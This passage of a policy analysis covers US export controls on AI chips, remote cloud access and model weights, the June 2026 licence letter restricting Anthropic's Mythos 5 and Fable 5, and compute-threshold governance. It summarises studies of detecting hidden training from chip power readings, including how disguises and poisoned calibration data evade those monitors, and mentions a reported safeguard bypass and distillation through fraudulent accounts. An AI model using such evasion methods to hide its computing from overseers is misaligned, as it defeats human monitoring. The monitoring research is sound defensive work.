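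The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let BIS close this gap by licensing remote access in the same way as exports. The House-passed text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access by a foreign person, over the internet or another network, to any item under US export jurisdiction. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

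The bill refers to access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a much lower standard than the EAR's definition of knowledge. A provider that never thought to ask who owned its largest customer might fall outside the November rule, but BIS could probably write a rule under the bill that covered such a provider. The bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

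The bill sets no threshold for computing power and names no countries, so BIS would have to decide both. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS's authority would extend well beyond AI chips, to a wide range of items used through the cloud. Software companies that grew under the 2014 opinion could then face licence requirements too. The Senate version gives more guidance by mentioning the training of AI models that could help someone design, acquire or use WMD, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance harmful to human rights. This is a sort of purpose test, but it depends on what a model could do, which a provider can't know before training ends.

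FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an American campaign group, argues that the bill would stop foreign adversaries from reaching technology that they are not allowed to acquire physically. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model through remote access. If that is right, section 744.24 depends on the argument that a provider "transfers" its chips when it takes on a new customer, even though the chips do not move and the provider still controls them. A provider would have few ways to challenge that argument, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules.

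The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee as the latest action. Interest in chip controls rose sharply in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips. Talking Points Memo reported on 24 November that many Republicans were signalling support for a tighter export control bill, possibly enough to override a presidential veto. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, named smuggling and remote access as ways China obtains advanced chips. Whether senators will take up the House bill or write a new one is uncertain.

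## AI models: the 2025 weights threshold and the 2026 licence letter

Controls on chips and rented computing power affect who can train a powerful AI model. The United States has also tried, in two ways, to control who can use a finished one. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some models to the control list based on the amount of computing power used to train them, but BIS never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent an "is informed" letter restricting two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

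### Model weights on the control list

An AI model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with 10^26 or more operations.

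BIS chose the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Designs are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Weights are also easy to carry away. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and one leak can lead to copies worldwide.

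BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance because more computation generally produces a better model for a given design. It promised to consider other measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to build weapons or mount cyberattacks.

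A customs laboratory cannot measure this parameter as it can measure the speed of a frequency converter. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. An inspector can read the number of weights from the file but not the number of tokens, so officials would have depended on the developer's records.

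The licence requirement applied worldwide. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could receive listed weights without a licence if they met security conditions, almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Officials would generally have presumed that licence applications for everyone else should be refused. The rule also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

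The entry also defined a controlled end use. Buyers in the partner countries could get advanced chips without a licence only if they certified, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a 4E091 model.

### What the entry left out

BIS excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the control. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, since a weapons programme would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download.

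The second exclusion allowed the threshold to rise. A closed model needed a licence only if its training compute reached the larger of 10^26 operations and N, where N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. If N rose to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence, without any action by BIS. N has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on which benchmarks officials use to compare models and on how efficiently a developer trains. BIS allowed developers to classify their own models using official guidance or to ask for a ruling.

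Companies could also adapt an open model without bringing it under the entry if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of N, whichever was higher.

The exclusion that mattered most in 2026 was for access to closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which sends customers' questions to the developer's computers and returns the answers. Most customers use closed models this way. BIS placed no new restrictions on this access because it wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

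### From non-enforcement to removal

Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The announcement did not change the regulations. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the rule and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet subject to congressional review but that the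 instruction not to enforce the rule was.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The formal rescission came in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule deleted ECCN 4E091 but kept a few other parts of the 2025 framework.

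The weights entry was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Enforcing it would probably not have helped, because Anthropic's customers used the models through its servers, which the entry did not cover, and the entry exempted foreign employees of American companies from its limits on releasing weights to foreigners.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

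Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

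At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including giving any foreign person access, wherever they were. Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California. Reuters reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

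Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic could have applied for a licence. The company described the letter as an order to suspend foreign access. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

### Two accounts of the risk

The dispute began with a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and the company disagreed about how much this mattered.

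Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models' abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the weakness, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He compared the consequences to a working cyber weapon and described the letter as a reluctant last resort.

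Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The company thought perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer at present, and that applying the same standard to all developers would therefore stop almost every new release. But it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

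Neither side published enough evidence to settle how serious the weakness was. Anthropic may have been both right that the demonstration was minor and too slow to take the government's request seriously. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, but they may not have seen everything the government had.

Both sides also had reasons to argue as they did. Anthropic was losing access to its customers while preparing to sell shares to the public. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

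### Partial relief and withdrawal

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models.

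Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it was the weaker model. Mythos 5 went to a short list of organisations that officials had checked, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety depended on the disputed safeguards. The second letter thus replaced a ban on all foreigners with an end-user control based on a list of approved users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In Fortune, Bove (2026) reported Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The public statements did not specify which change to the models or safeguards had led to the withdrawal.

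### Is a model an item under the EAR?

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Weights fit this scheme best. Rozenshtein describes them as the technology itself, and the 2025 rule also put them in the technology part of the control list.

The June letter, however, named the models as well as their weights. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this new. By statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any item that required Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can hardly refer to AI systems of this kind.

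This gap alone would probably not defeat the letter, because a model includes its weights and the government could argue that the letter covered at least those. The harder problem is that ordinary customers never receive the weights.

### Is remote access a release?

An export under the EAR usually means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or source code.

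*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that this exchange is not a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that under BIS's cloud opinions, remote use of software is not an export. The firm reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers think BIS needs new authority to control such use.

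Commerce could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that if the possibility of reconstructing source code from object code does not make providing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing access one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation produces a model with its own weights and does not give the customer Anthropic's.

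Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that explains how to use controlled attack software might qualify, and the customer does receive it. But the letter did not refer to particular answers, and this theory would not easily justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a tax form. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate controlled answers from the rest.

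| What counts as the export | Whom the control would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary customers receive no weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | The letter identified no such information |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use as outside its rules |

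The theory based on weights has the firmest legal basis, but it mainly affects Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that the company may have needed some of them to repair the safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff for Mythos 5, which removed the part of the control that was easiest to defend in court. He kept the requirement for most outside users, although it was the hardest part to defend.

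The government's broad theory that using a model amounts to receiving it is also hard to reconcile with the EAR's exception for published software and technology. Under that theory, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to the general public, which begins to resemble publication. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exception as a plausible defence. The defence is weak if customers receive only answers, because the model itself remains secret, but the government's claim that access is a release is then weak too.

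### Military intelligence and a worldwide rule

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the "is informed" paragraph of the military-intelligence rule. That paragraph covers items that may be diverted to military-intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia.

The word "diverted" gives the government some room to argue its case, because a customer in Canada can forward a model's answer to Beijing in seconds, and a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

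The 2026 letter applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, a scope that Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". The chip letters of 2022 and 2025 concerned particular destinations. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the 2026 letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Nationality is also a poor guide to the risk, since an intelligence officer who can pose as a Canadian could pose as an American instead. If a small risk of diversion justifies controlling every foreign customer, the rule's list of countries has almost no effect.

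Section 744.22(b) also applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers of items subject to the EAR. Even a convincing case that Chinese intelligence was involved would not make remote access an export, re-export or transfer of such an item.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

The letter's other basis, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, fits a worldwide control better. It allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, whether or not a military-intelligence user is involved. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

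The section has two weaknesses as a basis for the licence letter. The first is that it still concerns exports and transfers of technology, so the argument about access remains. The second is procedural. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the act to require before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If it had not, they asked what authority it had to skip the process.

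Rozenshtein's judgement that the legal framework was plausible differs from the other two analyses mostly in emphasis and timing. He wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its legal basis. He meant that export law covers intangible technology and lets BIS act at once by letter, but he thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay and Mayer Brown's analysis were written with knowledge of the letter's grounds, and both found its reasoning novel.

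On these arguments, Commerce could probably restrict foreigners' access to the weights, but it probably could not require a licence for ordinary questions and answers under the rules as they stood. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The United States already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia, but the statute protects the free flow of "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

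### Congress and the court

The House members asked twelve questions about the letter's legal basis, the evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They wanted to know whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Other departments review licence applications but do not have to formally approve "is informed" letters, although several agencies helped to prepare them in the 1990s. Kessler denied that the letter resulted from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive, which the Wall Street Journal had reported. He said it was based on the government's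 own evaluation of the risk and indicated that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

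Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the court little to cancel. Legion could still argue that the case matters because Lutnick had kept the option of restoring the requirement. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits, so it remains unsettled whether access to a model can be an export.

### The process after the letter

An executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the letter, comes closest to a standing process. It required agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted early users. Axios reported an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities.

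The letter put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary route. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. On the day Anthropic received partial relief, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step.

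Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify technical parameters for the models that worried it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers would know which models need a licence. Kessler expected more rules on model releases but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. The November 2026 rule then removed the only control list entry written for model weights, and Morrison Foerster lists no replacement among the rule's changes.

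### Speed and missing criteria

The letter's main advantage was speed. Agencies had studied model controls for about a year before BIS published the Diffusion Rule, and exporters then had four months to prepare. In June 2026 the models went offline within hours after the letter arrived. The letter also allowed the government to act on a reported weakness in a particular product. A compute threshold does not capture such weaknesses, because two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different safeguards.

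The letter was fast, but it came without a published standard. Under the 2025 rule, a developer could count its model's training operations and see whether it needed a licence. After the Anthropic letter, a rival with a similar model could not tell whether it would receive one too, or how strong its safeguards had to be. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to send similar letters about other models with comparable abilities. Just Security observes that "is informed" letters normally concern particular trading partners and often come before public restrictions. For AI chips in 2022, a public threshold followed in six weeks. The letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended in private commitments, so other developers learned little about what the government would accept.

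### Sorting users by nationality

A chip exporter has a delivery address and usually a corporate customer whose owners it can look up. An AI company may know only an email address and a payment card, and neither proves citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to screen, because an American bank may have thousands of foreign employees who use the same connection. The June letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it could not tell which users were American.

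With more notice, Anthropic could have asked users for passports or residence permits. Checking these would have been slow and intrusive for a product with so many users, and some people would have passed with forged or borrowed documents. The second letter avoided most of this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. This kind of end-user control can work for a powerful model with a few hundred institutional customers, but it is much less suited to a consumer product because officials would have to approve an enormous number of users.

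### Effects on allies

The 2025 rule gave preferential treatment to companies from 18 partner countries and territories, but the 2026 letter made no distinction between a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. As worded, the letter even covered staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

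Allies did not benefit from the first relaxation either, because the approved users of Mythos 5 were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at one of these organisations could use the model again from 26 June, but the French government could not.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to advanced models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the countries producing the models can revoke it within days. They recommend that other states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources regionally and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Few states can afford to train a leading model themselves.

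The fallback is improving. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In an assessment by the British and American government institutes, it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. In another test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of software exploitation, while the best closed models reached it in about 20.

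These results bear on whether a control like the June letter can work. By the reasoning of the 2025 rule, restricting a closed model makes sense only while it can do something dangerous that open models cannot. In the summer of 2026, open models still could not match closed ones on the hardest cyberattacks, but if Anthropic's account is right, they could match them on the capability that prompted the letter.

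## Dangerous training below compute thresholds

The 2025 control-list entry for model weights was based on the assumption that a model dangerous enough to control would take at least 10^26 operations to train. Developers can now reach dangerous capabilities with far fewer, sometimes without intending to evade the controls. An end-use rule might cover these cases, but only if some company in the supply chain, from chipmaker to model developer, knows what the training is for.

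### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including tests of their capabilities, and the results would mostly determine which precautions they needed.

Training compute works well as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without reading the developer's code. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

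They also called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More operations usually reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors usually make it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but none of these links is exact. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter picks out, but they can't correct the mistake if the filter misses a dangerous one. That risk seemed modest in July 2024, when no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations.

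### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding methods and data that produce the same capability with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated this efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of about ten a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025 for matching a capability level that earlier models had already reached. These estimates are shaky because developers often do not publish their training compute.

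Even the lower rates quickly make a threshold out of date. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a developer will need about 10^25 in two years. If it falls tenfold each year, the developer will need 10^24. A Chinese company could complete that training in under six weeks on the 758 H100s it can rent without a licence.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to worry less about small training runs, because many of the efficiency gains from better algorithms grow with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Small developers' gains may therefore be below the headline rates. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations,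 and the estimates for larger runs are extrapolations. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which may help small developers too.

Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of full speed, 5,000 H100s would complete 10^25 operations in about two months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement do. They cite a survey that located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

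### Distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed by far more than a year of algorithmic progress does. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that a model with 8 billion weights needs 1.2 million chip-hours to train from scratch but only about 622 when distilled, nearly 2,000 times fewer. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators make a more cautious allowance, of up to ten times, when they assess a model that reuses another.

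Outsiders can distil a model without its owner's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation alone is poor evidence of a dangerous purpose.

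### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out when counting a model's training compute, because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the original training and seldom more than 14 per cent. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. At roughly that level, they find a statistically significant gain of about 2 per cent in general performance.

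Some developers now go far beyond that level. Cursor, a coding-tool company, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes an employee as saying that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. If that refers to compute, Cursor added about three times as much as it inherited. OpenAI also concentrated on training after the initial, general stage when it made GPT-5. Epoch AI (2025) gives this as one reason GPT-5 took fewer operations to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

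A weapons programme may need much less compute than Cursor did. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a narrow skill without improving general ability much, and someone who wants help with one class of toxins does not need a better all-round model. Developers can also enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute.

### Heavy computing at the time of use

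A user can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer a question can make up for about 100 times less training compute, within limits. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found that reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering.

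Such heavy use is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but an attacker who needs one working exploit pays for it only once. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime based on training compute imposes duties on the use of a finished model.

### Small specialised models

President Biden's executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A single eight-chip H100 server running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach that figure in about a year.

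Heim and Koessler doubted that compute thresholds suited specialised biological tools, such as models that predict protein structure. These tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, their abilities depend more on data quality, and researchers know less about how compute improves them. A threshold low enough to cover the dangerous tools could also cover much ordinary academic biology.

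### What each company can observe

In all these cases, a regulator could not judge whether training is dangerous from the number of operations alone, and would need information from someone who knows more. The table shows what the main companies can usually observe. "Data-centre operator" here means a company that rents space and power to chip owners, though one company may play several of the roles listed.

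| | Chip seller | Data-centre operator | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | The buyer, who may resell | The tenant | The account holder, who may be a front | Its own clients and funders |
| Chip-hours | Only the number of chips sold | A rough estimate from power use | Yes, from billing | Yes |
| Power use | Only the chip's rated power | Yes, for the room or rack | Yes, often for each chip | Often |
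| Network pattern | No | Only if it runs the network | Yes | Partly |
| Code and data | No | No | Only if contracts and encryption allow | Yes |
| Model behaviour | No | No | Only if it can use the model | Yes, if it runs the right tests |

A cloud provider can often tell that a customer is running a large job, but normally only the developer sees the code, data and results together. An honest developer can report what it finds, but the developer's own purpose is in question, and a dishonest one has a strong incentive to describe a toxin model as vaccine research.

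*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes techniques that would let a customer prove certain facts about a computing job without handing over its code or data. They suit facts that a machine can check, such as the number of operations, but not the customer's plans for the model.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have recently made good progress on the easier problem of telling from physical signals whether a chip is training a model at all. During training, a chip runs the model forwards to get an answer, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Using a finished model requires only the forward step.

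In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second from counters built into Nvidia chips. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. They then tested 20 kinds of disguise for training. When the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. An operator that controls the software could also forge the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

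An outside sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of training, model use and non-AI work. They told the three apart with 97 per cent accuracy. The best disguise for training mixed small weight updates with ordinary use of the model, and a classifier not trained on it detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. They raised detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update. The four disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

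*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach by recording the work an operator had declared and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an operator that secretly trains during the initial calibration recording can make later training look normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 calibration samples hid a later run.

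Inspectors may get access only to the power supply of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter at that level and looked for the regular pulse that training produces about once a second. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. Other machinery with a similar cycle can cause false alarms. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead uses power readings to set an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing of any type.

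These results are promising but come from small or simulated systems. The largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight chips, while a leading developer uses many thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and use could also become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge.

Even a perfect detector would not reveal what the training is for, because chips perform the same steps whether a protein model is meant for vaccines or toxins. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their method cannot read code, data or weights, since this protects customers' secrets, but most evidence of purpose is in the code and data.

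### False alarms

Suppose a cloud provider screened jobs directly for dangerous training. In this example, which uses invented figures, the provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are dangerous. The screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The provider gets about 209 alarms, of which only 4 per cent are correct. That chance falls far short of knowledge under US export law, so an alarm would work more like one of BIS's red flags. True alarms would outnumber false ones only if the screen wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.09 per cent of harmless jobs.

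A second check helps if it relies on different evidence, which might be the customer's ownership and funding. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about eight dangerous jobs and four harmless ones flagged, so two in three alarms would be correct. Rechecking the same power readings would not achieve this, because a harmless job that looked odd the first time would probably look odd again.

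Screening with a training detector would be much worse. If 3,000 of the 10,000 jobs were training runs, a perfect detector would flag all 3,000, and at most 10 of them would be dangerous.

### Definitions of "dangerous training"

A purpose test also needs a definition that companies can apply. Four candidates compare as follows.

| Training is dangerous if | Clarity | When someone can know | Capabilities nobody intended |
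|---|---|---|---|
| The developer intends a weapons use | Fairly clear, since export law already uses similar tests | Before training, but often only the developer knows | Not covered |
| It uses dangerous data | Clear if a government lists the data | Before training, for anyone who can see the data | Covered only if they come from listed data |
| Tests show a dangerous capability | Clear once officials fix a test and a pass mark | During or after training | Covered if testers look for them |
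| The model lacks safeguards | Unclear without an agreed standard | Usually shortly before release | Covered if the safeguards happen to block them |

Defining dangerous training by the developer's intent is closest to how existing catch-all controls work. This definition covers a military laboratory that fine-tunes a model to design nerve agents, but not a company that tries to build a better programming assistant and finds that it can also break into networks. A broader definition could include a developer that knows its training will very probably produce such an ability. If a company's last model passed a hacking test, the company would find it hard to deny that it expected a stronger successor to pass too.

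Lists of dangerous data have some of the same problems as control lists. A developer could avoid a rule for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences by adding enough ordinary text to the training data, much as weapons programmes have bought equipment just below a listed parameter. Data lists also do little to limit hacking ability, because models can learn to hack from the same code they use to learn ordinary programming.

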